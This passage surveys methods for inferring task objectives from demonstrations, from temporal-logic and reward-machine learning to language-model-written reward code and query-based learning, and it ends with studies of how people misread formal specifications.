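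Raha and colleagues give up the guarantee of finding the smallest formula. In their example, a robot empties office wastebins into a container. The positive trace goes through the office and then to the container. One negative trace visits these in the wrong order, and two others cross a wet area. The algorithm first lists short formulas that place events in a fixed order, along with their "always" counterparts. Two of them are useful here: "visit the office and, at some later step, the container", which rules out the trace with the wrong order, and "never enter the wet area", which rules out the other two. A further procedure joins them:

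$$F\,(o \wedge F\,X\,c)\;\wedge\;G\,\neg w$$

A strict search for the smallest formula would do worse on these traces. The formula $X\,X\,X\,X\,o$, "the robot is in the office at the fifth step", also separates the traces and has five symbols instead of ten.

The algorithm can return a formula early and keep improving it while it runs. It handles formulas about ten times as large as earlier methods could. Raha and colleagues write that people typically find LTL formulas easy to interpret. That is fair for the wastebin formula but much less obvious for the long formulas their algorithm makes possible.

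### Weighing formulas by probability

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, reduce the search space by allowing only three kinds of clause:

- $G\,\tau$: a condition holds throughout, such as "no collision";
- $\pi \to F\,\omega$: if a subtask is required, the agent eventually completes it;
- $\pi_1 \to (\neg\omega_2\ U\ \omega_1)$: if subtask 1 is required, the agent does not complete subtask 2 before it.

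A formula joins any number of these clauses with "and". The user supplies the candidate conditions and subtasks, and the labelling function that grounds them, so the algorithm only chooses which clauses to include. It returns a probability for each formula. By Bayes's theorem, this is proportional to the formula's *prior* (its probability before any data) times its *likelihood* (the probability of the demonstrations if the formula is right).

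The prior includes each candidate condition and each subtask with probability 0.8, then draws a random ordering of the subtasks. Shah and colleagues tried several ways to draw this ordering, including one fixed sequence for all subtasks and several independent sequences.

A true likelihood would require a model of the demonstrator and the environment. Shah and colleagues use a substitute that needs neither. The $N$ clauses of a formula can be true or false in $2^N$ combinations, and only one makes the whole formula true, so each demonstration that satisfies the formula adds credit in proportion to $2^N$. If every demonstration satisfies both a formula with five clauses and one with three, each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the longer formula by four. After ten demonstrations, the factor is about a million. A demonstration that violates a formula roughly cancels the credit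 from four that satisfy it.

This rule favours long formulas, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz prefer short ones. The prior also favours long formulas, because it makes each condition four times as likely to be included as left out. When Shah and colleagues tried a likelihood that ignores the number of clauses, the algorithm favoured simple formulas that conveyed little about the task. Their method limits the forms that clauses can take and the list they come from, so a reader can read a long formula one familiar clause at a time.

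They tested it on setting a dinner table. Six people gave 71 demonstrations with up to eight pieces, and had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece and put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. Shah and colleagues describe the most probable formula from all 71 demonstrations in words. Written out in their notation, it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
& G\,\tau_c \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{8}(\pi_i \to F\,\omega_i)\\
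\wedge\;& (\pi_{\text{large}} \to (\neg\omega_{\text{small}}\ U\ \omega_{\text{large}})) \;\wedge\; (\pi_{\text{large}} \to (\neg\omega_{\text{bowl}}\ U\ \omega_{\text{large}}))\\
\wedge\;& (\pi_{\text{small}} \to (\neg\omega_{\text{bowl}}\ U\ \omega_{\text{small}})) \;\wedge\; (\pi_{\text{fork}} \to (\neg\omega_{\text{spoon}}\ U\ \omega_{\text{fork}}))
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\tau_c$ means that the wrists are clear of the centrepiece, $\pi_i$ that the meal requires piece $i$, and $\omega_i$ that piece $i$ is in place. Twelve of the thirteen clauses are correct. The last one, which puts the fork before the spoon, was never part of the task, but only four of the 71 demonstrations broke it. At the rate of four to one, those four offset only about 16 of the other 67.

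In a second application, Shah and colleagues simulated 24 air-combat exercises, and an expert judged whether each had met three objectives. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. On exercises held out from training, the formulas learned for this objective had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.88, compared with 0.48 for neural networks. The most probable formula learned from all 24 exercises also required the friendly side to shoot down 75 per cent of the enemy fighters and release its weapons. When Shah and colleagues examined this formula, they recognized that neither condition belonged to the objective, and explained that both had often occurred in successful exercises.

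A human check ought to catch this kind of error, but the people who caught this one had designed the method and were reading the objective as a plain English sentence.

Counting clauses is a rough way to estimate how unlikely it is that a run would satisfy a formula by accident. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2018) use that probability itself. Their method takes demonstrations, a model of the environment and a pool of candidate formulas. Let $p$ be the probability that random actions satisfy a formula, and $q$ the share of the demonstrations that satisfy it. The principle of maximum entropy selects the model of the demonstrator that assumes nothing beyond the rate $q$. This model multiplies the probability of every satisfying run under random action by $q/p$, and that of every violating run by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. For $n$ demonstrations,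 the logarithm of the likelihood, compared with random action, is then

$$n\left[\,q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

The formula earns this score only if the demonstrator satisfies it more often than chance would.

Suppose a parcel robot moving at random reaches the dock in time in 20 per cent of runs, and reaches it in time without coming close to anyone in 5 per cent. If ten demonstrations all reach the dock in time and keep clear of people, the formula "reach the dock" scores $10\ln 5 \approx 16.1$, "reach the dock and keep clear of people" scores $10\ln 20 \approx 30.0$, and "always true" scores 0. If one of the ten comes close to someone, the stricter formula's score drops to 23.8, which is still the highest.

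The score depends only on which runs satisfy a formula, so a short formula and a longer equivalent get the same score. The output is short only if the pool contains short formulas. In one experiment, the agent had to cross a grid to a charging point without touching lava, and if it touched water, it had to dry off before charging. This task is easy to describe in English but takes several nested operators to express in temporal logic.

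### Inferring a reward machine

Algorithms can also infer an automaton from traces with known outcomes. The automaton must assign the right outcome to every trace. To keep it small, an algorithm can search all automata with one state, then all those with two, and so on, until it finds one that fits. Alternatively, it can start from a large tree with a separate state for each distinct prefix of the traces, and merge states as long as no successful trace ends in the same state as a failed one.

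The number of candidate automata also grows quickly with the number of states. With four possible events, each state needs four transitions, so there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to connect two states and $5^{20}$, about 95 trillion, to connect five. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with given examples is NP-hard.

An extraction method also needs to know which runs succeeded and which failed. In 2019, Toro Icarte and colleagues inferred reward machines from the traces of an agent exploring an environment that already gave rewards, so the objective existed and only its structure was unknown. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* continues this line of work for noisy settings. Demonstrations contain no rewards, so a method that starts from them has to treat the teacher's runs as successes and find failures elsewhere.

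The four wastebin traces are enough to infer a small machine. One state cannot separate them, because every trace would end in it. Two states can, if the machine starts in A and pays a reward of 1 when the run ends in B:

| Event | Next state from A | Next state from B |
|---|---|---|
| hallway | A | B |
| office | A | A |
| container | B | A |
| wet area | B | A |

On the positive trace, the machine stays in A at the office, moves to B at the container, and then stays in B. All three negative traces end in A. No smaller machine fits these traces, and a reader can understand every entry in the table. But the machine also rewards a robot that walks through the wet area once and does nothing else.

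A machine for the sensible rule (visit the office first and the container later, and never enter the wet area) needs four states: nothing done yet, office visited, finished and failed. An algorithm that stops at the smallest machine would never reach this one. The readable form does help here, because anyone who follows the "wet area" row will see the problem.

### Language models that write reward code

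Programs can express objectives that would be awkward as formulas or automata. In 2023, Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, in which a large language model writes reward functions as code and revises them according to how well the trained agents do on the true reward. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, do without the true reward and without a description of the task. Their method works from demonstrations in a loop:

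1. A language model reads some of the expert's runs and writes a first set of Python functions, each of which takes a state and returns a number.
2. The algorithm scores each function by how well it separates the expert's states from *negative* states, which at first come from an agent that acts at random.
3. It picks functions to improve, with a preference for high scores, and gives the language model their code together with states that they score badly. The model writes corrected versions, and the best functions survive. This step repeats for up to 100 generations.
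4. An agent trains on the best function. Its runs join the negative examples, and the search resumes.

In the maze and phone tasks, Sapora and colleagues skipped the repetition in step 4 because the first search was enough. In the simulated walking tasks, they ran the loop ten times.

The scoring rule, or fitness function, comes from an earlier method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL):

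$$f(r)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_e}[\log D_r(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_n}[\log(1-D_r(s))],\qquad D_r(s)=\frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

$S_e$ contains the expert's states, $S_n$ contains the negative states, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. $D_r(s)$ estimates the probability that state $s$ came from the expert. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is 0.5, a reward of 2 gives an estimate of 0.94 and a reward of −2 gives 0.21. Fitness therefore rises when expert states receive high rewards and negative states receive low ones.

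This function does not measure length, so the search does not reward programs for being short. Other evolutionary methods include a length term. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) evolves programs that detect events such as collisions in simulated physics, and subtracts a penalty for long programs from the score.

Sapora and colleagues trained agents on the learned rewards in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and measured their returns under the simulator's reward function. For comparison, they also trained agents directly on that true reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. AIRL and a related method, GAIL, learn from demonstrations with neural networks instead of code. The table gives averages over five training runs.

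| Task | PPO, true reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2106 | 1902 | 2056 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 2229 | 790 | 1982 | 2108 |
| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 6085 | 3871 | 5521 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 5921 | 4772 | 6521 | 6512 |

On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the code written by GPT-4o gives a return only 3 per cent below that of the true reward. On Ant, both versions of GRACE beat the neural methods. On Walker, returns vary so much between training runs that small differences mean little. On Humanoid, GAIL with 200 demonstrations clearly beats GRACE, which contradicts the claim by Sapora and colleagues that GRACE consistently matches or outperforms the baselines. They suspect that language models have trouble with the long lists of numbers that describe a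 humanoid body. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

In a set of maze tasks, GRACE needed only eight expert runs per task. Its agents always opened two doors in the required order, while GAIL's did so 37 per cent of the time with 2,000 expert runs. But GRACE's search often proposed a reward that ignored the order of the doors. For a task of moving two balls to particular rooms, it sometimes proposed a reward for picking up and dropping both balls anywhere. Sapora and colleagues note that a suitable negative example easily corrects such errors. Someone who knew the instruction and read the code might also catch them.

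The GRACE paper describes the Python code as "inherently interpretable and verifiable", but does not test this on people. Its interpretability experiment tests whether GRACE produces reusable code, by counting how often later programs call functions that the search had already written. Reuse may be a sign of tidy code, but it is not evidence that a person can tell whether the reward is right.

The reward that they print for Hopper gives an idea of the difficulty. With $x^+ = \max(0, x)$ and $x^- = \max(0, -x)$, its 36 lines amount to

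$$r = 3x_5^{+} - x_5^{-} \;-\!\!\sum_{i\in\{2,3,4,6,7,10\}}\!\! x_i^{+}\;-\sum_{i\in\{0,1\}}\left(2x_i^{+}+2.5x_i^{-}\right)$$

A person can calculate this by hand for any state, but the code refers to the quantities only by number. In the standard version of Hopper, $x_5$ is the robot's forward speed, so the large bonus makes sense, but a reader has to find that out elsewhere. The comments in the code can also mislead. They describe a strong bonus for negative values of $x_0$ and $x_1$, but the code as printed penalizes negative values more steeply than positive ones.

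Another printed program rewards an agent for setting a timer on an Android phone. Its functions have meaningful names, and its structure is easy to follow. The agent gets 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for correct digits, and 100 once the digits match the request. A reader can see from a comment that matching digits count as success even if the timer has not started, and can decide whether that is acceptable.

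A less visible fault is in how the program reads the screen. One search pattern matches minutes and seconds, and the program sets the hours to zero. If the screen showed "1 hour 5 minutes 0 seconds", the program would read it as five minutes and give the full reward to an agent that was supposed to set a five-minute timer. To notice this, a reader has to work through a text-matching expression in a listing of about 220 lines.

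*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model less to do than earlier work did. The model writes the structure of a program, and a numerical optimizer fits the thresholds and weights to five demonstrations. The scoring rule favours programs that recognize the current stage of the task and whose output rises as the task proceeds. A neural network used in place of the program followed the progress of successful runs slightly better, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.97, but was much worse at ranking a mixture of successes and failures, at 0.60 against 0.80. A program can therefore be worth using for its performance alone.

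The agent's objective in this method, however, is a separate signal of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the program only adds hints along the way. If the program assigns the value $\phi(s)$ to a state $s$, its basic hint for moving to state $s'$ is $\gamma\phi(s')-\phi(s)$. Over a whole run these terms cancel except at the two ends, which is why hints of this form leave the optimal policies unchanged. A person who reads the program learns how the agent gets help during training, but would have to examine whatever produces the 1 or the 0 to check what counts as success.

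## Why different objectives fit the same demonstrations

Demonstrations usually show only successes, because failures can be dangerous to demonstrate. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) give the examples of medical devices and self-driving cars, where recording a failure could mean injuring a patient or hitting a pedestrian.

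If the demonstrations include only successes, the formula "true" always fits, because every possible trace satisfies it. Kasenberg and Scheutz's comparison with a random agent avoids this problem but requires a model of the environment. Without such a model, an algorithm needs another criterion for choosing among the formulas that fit.

### Short formulas and tight formulas

Suppose that ten simple conditions hold at every step of every recorded run of the parcel robot. Three of them are "more than a metre from people", "parcel on board" and "in the left aisle". The robot kept to the left aisle only because boxes blocked the right one that week. Besides reaching the dock, an objective can require any subset of these conditions, so $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ candidates fit the recordings. Half of them don't require the parcel to be on board. Of those that do, half confine the robot to the left aisle,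 so only 256 require the parcel and let the robot use either aisle.

Choosing the shortest candidate gives "true", which has no conditions, while choosing the tightest, the one that the fewest traces satisfy, gives the candidate with all ten conditions, including the accidental one about the aisle.

Further demonstrations can correct the tight formula but not the short one. If someone clears the boxes and the demonstrator uses the right aisle once, that run violates all 512 candidates that mention the left aisle, so the algorithm can discard them. No successful run can rule out a candidate that omits the parcel, because a run with the parcel on board satisfies that candidate too. An algorithm that prefers tight formulas will therefore eventually select the right one, provided the demonstrator drops every incidental condition at least once and never breaks a real one. Until then, the robot's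 objective forbids some harmless behaviour. In Shah and colleagues' table-setting formula, the rule that put the fork before the spoon was an incidental condition of this kind.

Tightness needs a limit when the language is richer than ten fixed conditions, since a long enough formula can describe the recordings exactly and exclude everything else. Roy and colleagues therefore combine the two preferences, following a proposal that Avellaneda and Petrenko made for automata in 2018. The user sets a maximum size $n$. The algorithm then returns a formula that

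- every recording satisfies,
- has size at most $n$, and
- is minimal, in that no other formula meeting these two requirements allows only a proper subset of the traces it allows.

For automata, the search starts from a one-state machine that accepts every trace. A constraint solver then looks for a machine within the size limit that still accepts all the recordings but accepts a strictly smaller set of traces than the current machine. The algorithm repeats this step until no such machine exists. Comparing LTL formulas is harder, so for them the algorithm also generates traces and excludes them to steer the search. These "negative examples" carry no information about the intent, because nobody has judged them to be failures.

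The size limit brings back some of the ambiguity. Suppose it leaves room for only three of the robot's ten conditions, and the conditions are independent of one another. There are then 120 ways to choose three, 84 of which omit the parcel, and none of the resulting formulas is tighter than another. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that several minimal formulas can exist, but their algorithms return only one.

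Roy and colleagues tested their method on 12 common LTL patterns, generating 10,000 satisfying traces of ten steps from each. The faster of their two algorithms returned a formula at least as strict as the original for five of the 12, and the slower one for three. For the other seven patterns, some traces satisfy the faster algorithm's formula but violate the original. If the original were the intent, those traces would be edge cases that 10,000 successes did not exclude. To save time, they had limited the length of the traces on which the faster algorithm compares formulas, so its results are not guaranteed to be minimal. But even that guarantee would not have been enough to recover the originals. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can identify every automaton from successes alone, even with an endless supply of them, because it cannot tell whether the target allows only the traces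 seen so far or infinitely many more.

A formula can also be true of every run without being anyone's goal. Roy and colleagues learned from simulated flights of an unmanned aircraft that "a change in yaw angle is always accompanied by a change in roll angle". This is an informative description of how the aircraft flies, which is what they wanted. But if it were used as an objective, it would penalize turning without rolling, which the operator might not mind.

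### Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a numerical reward function rather than a set of conditions, has the same problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what remains uncertain about a reward function even with infinite data. Many reward functions can produce the same behaviour, so demonstrations leave the true one only *partially identifiable*.

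The best-known source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, with $\Phi$ set to 0 for states that end the task. The programs in *Beyond Pixels* provide hints of this kind. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such hints leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, but the hints can completely change how a reward function looks to a reader. Suppose the parcel robot starts in a storeroom and reaches the dock through a hallway. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the dock, where the task ends. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let $\Phi$ be 10 in the hallway and 0 elsewhere.

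| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| storeroom to hallway | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| wait in the hallway | 0 | 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 |
| hallway to dock | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |

Going straight to the dock earns $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ under the original reward and $9 - 0.9 \times 9 = 0.9$ under the shaped reward. Waiting in the hallway forever earns 0 under both. A robot trained on either function goes to the dock, but anyone who read the right-hand column would conclude that the robot should go to the hallway and avoid the dock.

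Skalse and colleagues describe another change, $S'$-redistribution, which alters the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average. Suppose a stretch of rough floor shakes the parcel off half the time. A reward function that gives 0 either way has the same average there as one that gives 5 when the parcel falls and −5 when it stays on. Every policy earns the same expected total under both, so we cannot tell from demonstrations whether the demonstrator minds losing parcels there. On a smoother floor, where the parcel falls once in ten crossings, the second function averages −4 per crossing, which gives the robot a reason to avoid the safer floor. Redistribution also allows any reward for transitions that are impossible in the recorded environment.

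Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. Let $f$ be the data that a reward function gives rise to, and $g$ whatever someone wants to compute from it. Skalse and colleagues call $f$ sufficient for $g$ if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. If $g$ is an optimal policy in the environment of the demonstrations, potential shaping and redistribution do no harm. If $g$ is a reader's judgement of what the robot is for, the hallway example violates the condition, and if $g$ is a policy for a building with different floors, the rough-floor example does. An ambiguity that training can tolerate may therefore still mislead a person who checks the result. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier findings that behaviour from several tasks leaves less ambiguity than behaviour from one.

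### Telling goals from mistakes

These examples assume that the demonstrator acts well, but people do not always do so, and a repeated mistake looks like a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function $R$ paired with a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. They suppose that an algorithm is given the person's exact policy $\pi$ and only has to find the pair for which $p(R) = \pi$.

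Any reward function fits, given a suitable planner. Among the pairs that reproduce the behaviour are these:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces $\pi$ regardless. This person wants nothing and acts from habit.
- The reward is 1 for whatever action $\pi$ takes in each state and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This person wants each movement for its own sake.
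- The reward is −1 for those same actions and 0 for the others, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. This person always does what they least want.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest pair would not exclude such absurd accounts. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Every fitting pair yields the policy in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs are close to that minimum because they consist of the policy and a few extra instructions. A realistic account also has to contain information about which actions were mistakes, and they argue that this makes it more complex. It also has a twin of about the same complexity, with the signs of planner and reward both reversed. For example, the twin of "wants the parcel delivered and is fairly competent" is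 "wants the parcel not delivered and is consistently bad at preventing it".

For any policy an agent adopts, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make the agent's loss at least half the worst possible. Watching the person in more environments can resolve much of the ambiguity if they act optimally, but it does not necessarily help if they don't.

One reply is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their theorem is false in some contrived languages, and defend it only for "reasonable" ones, a term with no settled definition. A more practical reply is to assume something about the planner. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people choose optimally, or that they choose better actions with higher probability. Evans and colleagues (2015) modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning,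 and inferred them together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such methods can work well on many well-specified problems, but point out that the assumption about the person, which they call a *normative assumption*, does not come from the observed behaviour. Another proposal treats apparent irrationality as the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely hard to apply and assumes that human goals are roughly those of evolution.

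Their result still allows good inference if someone supplies the missing assumption. They note that people often agree about when others are being irrational, which suggests that people already share such assumptions. For a parcel robot, an engineer can safely assume that the demonstrator was not trying to fail. A near miss in one of ten recordings is harder to classify, since it could be a slip or something the demonstrator considers acceptable. The strict formula still ranks highest under the maximum-entropy score of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, so the near miss counts as a slip, but that classification comes from the score's model of the demonstrator and not from the recording.

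It would be simpler to ask the person. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, an answer is also behaviour, and taking it at face value assumes that the person replies honestly and accurately. For a question about one concrete run, that assumption is far weaker than the ones needed for a theory of how the person plans.

### Membership and equivalence queries

Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987) is the classic way to learn an automaton by asking a teacher questions. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2026) describes its two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether the target automaton accepts a given trace. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a whole automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a trace that it classifies incorrectly.

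L\* uses membership queries to fill in a table of beginnings and continuations of traces. Two beginnings lead to the same state of the automaton if every continuation in the table gets the same verdict after both. When the table is complete enough to define an automaton, the algorithm submits that automaton in an equivalence query and uses any counterexample to extend the table. If the teacher makes no mistakes, L\* finds the smallest correct automaton, and the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states.

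To answer an equivalence query, the teacher must judge a complete formal objective and find a counterexample if there is one. Validating an objective requires the same ability, so a method that relies on equivalence queries assumes that people can validate objectives and cannot be used as evidence that they can.

Some researchers get the answers from elsewhere. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the learning agent answers both membership and equivalence queries by acting in the environment and observing the rewards, so the objective existed beforehand. Chen and colleagues put membership queries to a language model. They asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times per number whether binary numbers were divisible by three, and for several numbers most of its answers were wrong. For those numbers, repeating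 the question more times and taking the majority answer makes an error more likely. Their algorithm tolerates these errors, but their proof of convergence assumes perfect answers to the equivalence queries.

### Distinguishing queries

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, do without equivalence queries, on the grounds that non-experts may be able to judge a run but not a formula. Their algorithm works as follows:

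1. The teacher labels about ten initial traces as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The algorithm lists all LTL formulas up to a chosen size and nesting depth that agree with the labels, and adopts the smallest as its hypothesis.
3. It takes another formula from the list, a *rival*, and searches for a trace on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree. If none exists, the two are equivalent, and it drops the rival without asking anything.
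4. Otherwise the teacher labels that trace. The algorithm deletes every formula that disagrees with the label, and if this removes the hypothesis, the rival replaces it.
5. The algorithm repeats steps 3 and 4 until it can no longer tell any remaining formula apart from the hypothesis.

In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point the algorithm's hypothesis requires only that a delivery follow every pickup, while a rival formula also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The algorithm shows the teacher the trace "pickup, pickup, delivery". The teacher rejects it, so the algorithm adopts the rival, which is the correct formula.

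Every answer eliminates either the hypothesis or the rival, along with all formulas equivalent to it. A correct answer never eliminates the target, so if the target is on the list, the algorithm ends with a formula equivalent to the target. After the initial labels, it needs at most one question fewer than there are non-equivalent formulas. That is 1,023 questions for the parcel robot's 1,024 candidates, but ten good ones are enough. Each describes a run in which one condition fails and the other nine hold. In one run the parcel falls off, for example, and in another the robot uses the right aisle. No method can guarantee success with fewer questions, because the worse answer to a yes-or-no question leaves at least half of the candidates. Successful demonstrations alone would never have excluded the candidates that omit the parcel condition.

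Roy and Huang tested the algorithm on 36 target formulas with five random seeds each. Its queries could cover any sequence of events for 20 targets, but only runs possible in one of four simulated environments for the other 16. They also tried a shortcut that compares the hypothesis with only the three highest-ranked rivals in each round. The ranges in the table cover four ways of ranking the rivals.

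| | Any sequence | Possible runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Target found, all rivals compared | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Average labels needed, smallest rivals first | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Target found, three rivals compared | 64 to 100 of 100 | 40 to 64 of 80 |
| Wrong results exposed by 60 random tests | 44 of 44 | 3 of 135 |

The last row compares chosen traces with random ones. If a formula judges 60 random traces correctly, one can be 95 per cent confident that it misjudges at most about 5 per cent of such traces. In the environments, the wrong formulas that escaped detection misjudged at most an estimated 0.2 per cent of random runs, so random tests seldom exposed them.

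Restricting the algorithm to possible runs also limits what it can learn. In a simulated taxi, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver" are interchangeable, because delivery requires a pickup. If a parcel could not fall off in the training building, no question about possible runs would distinguish "reach the dock" from "reach the dock with the parcel". Questions also wouldn't help if the algorithm had no symbol for the parcel. The teacher would see a run that reaches the dock safely, assume the parcel was on board and approve the run.

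All the answers came from a program that evaluated the target formula on each trace. Roy and Huang leave human users and mistaken labels to future work. One wrong label permanently deletes the correct formula, and if a person mislabelled one trace in 20 at random, all 16 labels would be right only 44 per cent of the time. The experiments also assumed that the size of the target was known to within one symbol. In one run, raising the size limit to nine symbols produced 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

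The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". In the tests, simulated teachers supplied these hints too, already translated into logic. When the algorithm used hints to narrow the list, correct ones reduced the number of questions by up to 16 per cent, but incorrect ones lowered its success rate to between 54 and 74 per cent, even when it compared all rivals. Incorrect hints that only changed the order of the rivals did not cause this drop. Roy and Huang credit an earlier system by Gavran and colleagues (2020) with asking users to assess behaviours that distinguish candidate formulas, but its shorter list of candidates may not contain the target.

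### Queries about what the expert would do

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) describes an algorithm that infers a reward machine without seeing rewards, machine states or event labels. The algorithm has a model of the environment and can look up the probability of each expert action after any history. If two histories end in the same place but the expert then behaves differently, the machine must be in different states after them. For instance, a warehouse robot in the middle of the floor heads for the drop-off point if it has visited the pickup point, and for the pickup point otherwise. A constraint solver finds the machines, and the assignments of labels to places, that are consistent with all such differences.

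Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps add no further information, where $|S|$ is the number of places and $u_{\max}$ the largest number of machine states allowed. For a grid of 16 cells and four machine states, this limit is 256 steps, which allows far too many histories to list. The active version therefore samples candidate machines and looks for pairs of histories that lead to the same state in about half of them and to different states in the other half. If the expert then behaves differently after the two histories, this rules out about half of the candidates.

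In the warehouse task, more than 150,000 candidates fitted all histories of three steps. Shehab and colleagues kept 10,000 of them, and all 15 trials found the correct machine by length 12 using comparisons among samples of 100. Randomly chosen pairs had eliminated almost no candidates by length 20. In a task that required patrolling four rooms in order, 96.6 per cent of 30 trials succeeded by length 13 with samples of 200, while random selection left 378 candidates on average.

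The expert answering these queries was a computed policy, not a person. It was optimal for the true machine apart from some deliberate randomness, and the algorithm could read its action probabilities exactly. That optimality is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The queries concern what the expert would do, not what anyone would accept. The method recovers the machine's transitions and groups the grid cells under unnamed symbols, but a separate step has to fit the rewards. A reader would see that four cells share a symbol but would have to work out from the map and the fitted rewards that they are the danger zone.

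## Experiments in which people checked logical specifications

In most tests of the query methods, a program or a computed policy answered the algorithm's questions, so the answers were guaranteed to be correct. People who check an extracted formula can make mistakes, and a few experiments have measured how often they do.

### Early studies of the Z language

The experiments began in the 1990s with Z, a notation that describes software using sets and logical conditions. Rick Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists trained in Z. According to a summary by Siu and colleagues, these experts did not always reason logically about a specification and often relied on habits from ordinary language.

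Matching bias is the tendency to treat a case as relevant because it contains the words of the rule. Suppose a rule requires that any robot carrying a parcel have its warning light on. To find violations, a reader has to check robots carrying parcels and robots whose light is off. Matching bias draws attention to robots whose light is on, which cannot break the rule.

Specifications that referred to things in the real world led Vinter's participants to reason informally about those things. Years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

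Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer presented their 2014 results as a counterpoint. They tested students in a class on specification and verification. The students were right 89 per cent of the time about Z's symbols, 79 per cent about logical implications and 63 per cent about incomplete operations. Siu and colleagues reply that these students were in the middle of a formal methods course, and that the best score was for recognizing symbols. Scores were considerably lower on the tests that needed more than recall.

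### Misreadings of linear temporal logic

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) examines which mistakes people make with LTL and why. Before the study, two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which knew some LTL, noticed it.

Greenman and colleagues used three tasks: judging whether a trace satisfies a formula, translating a formula into English, and writing a formula for an English sentence. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Each trace had four states followed by a fifth that repeated forever. In the first round, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions and answered each other's. The researchers then gave the questions that exposed the most misunderstandings to three further groups. The table gives the percentage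 of wrong answers.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers who knew LTL | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one trace | 12 | 3 | 14 |
| Formula to English | 23 | 15 | 24 |
| English to formula | 47 | 28 | 47 |

The first row is the total of the errors that Greenman and colleagues classified, which was 82 of 728 answers, or 11 per cent. Random guessing would get 50 per cent wrong on this task, while the translation tasks had no fixed answers to guess from. The questions were chosen to expose errors, so the table is more reliable for comparing the difficulty of tasks than for estimating how often people misread everyday formulas.

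Many of the errors followed a pattern. Greenman and colleagues sorted them into a catalogue, which includes these misreadings:

| Formula | Common misreading | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $R\ U\ B$ | red may stay on forever without blue | blue must come on at some point |
| $R\ U\ G$ | red must go off when green comes on | red may stay on |
| $R$ | red comes on at some point | red is on in the first state |
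| $R \to X\,X\,X\,R$ | whenever red is on, it is on again three states later | the rule applies only to the first state |
| $F\,G\,R$ | once red comes on, it stays on | red may flicker before it stays on |

(In this table, $R$, $G$ and $B$ stand for the lights, except in the last row, where $G$ is the operator "always".)

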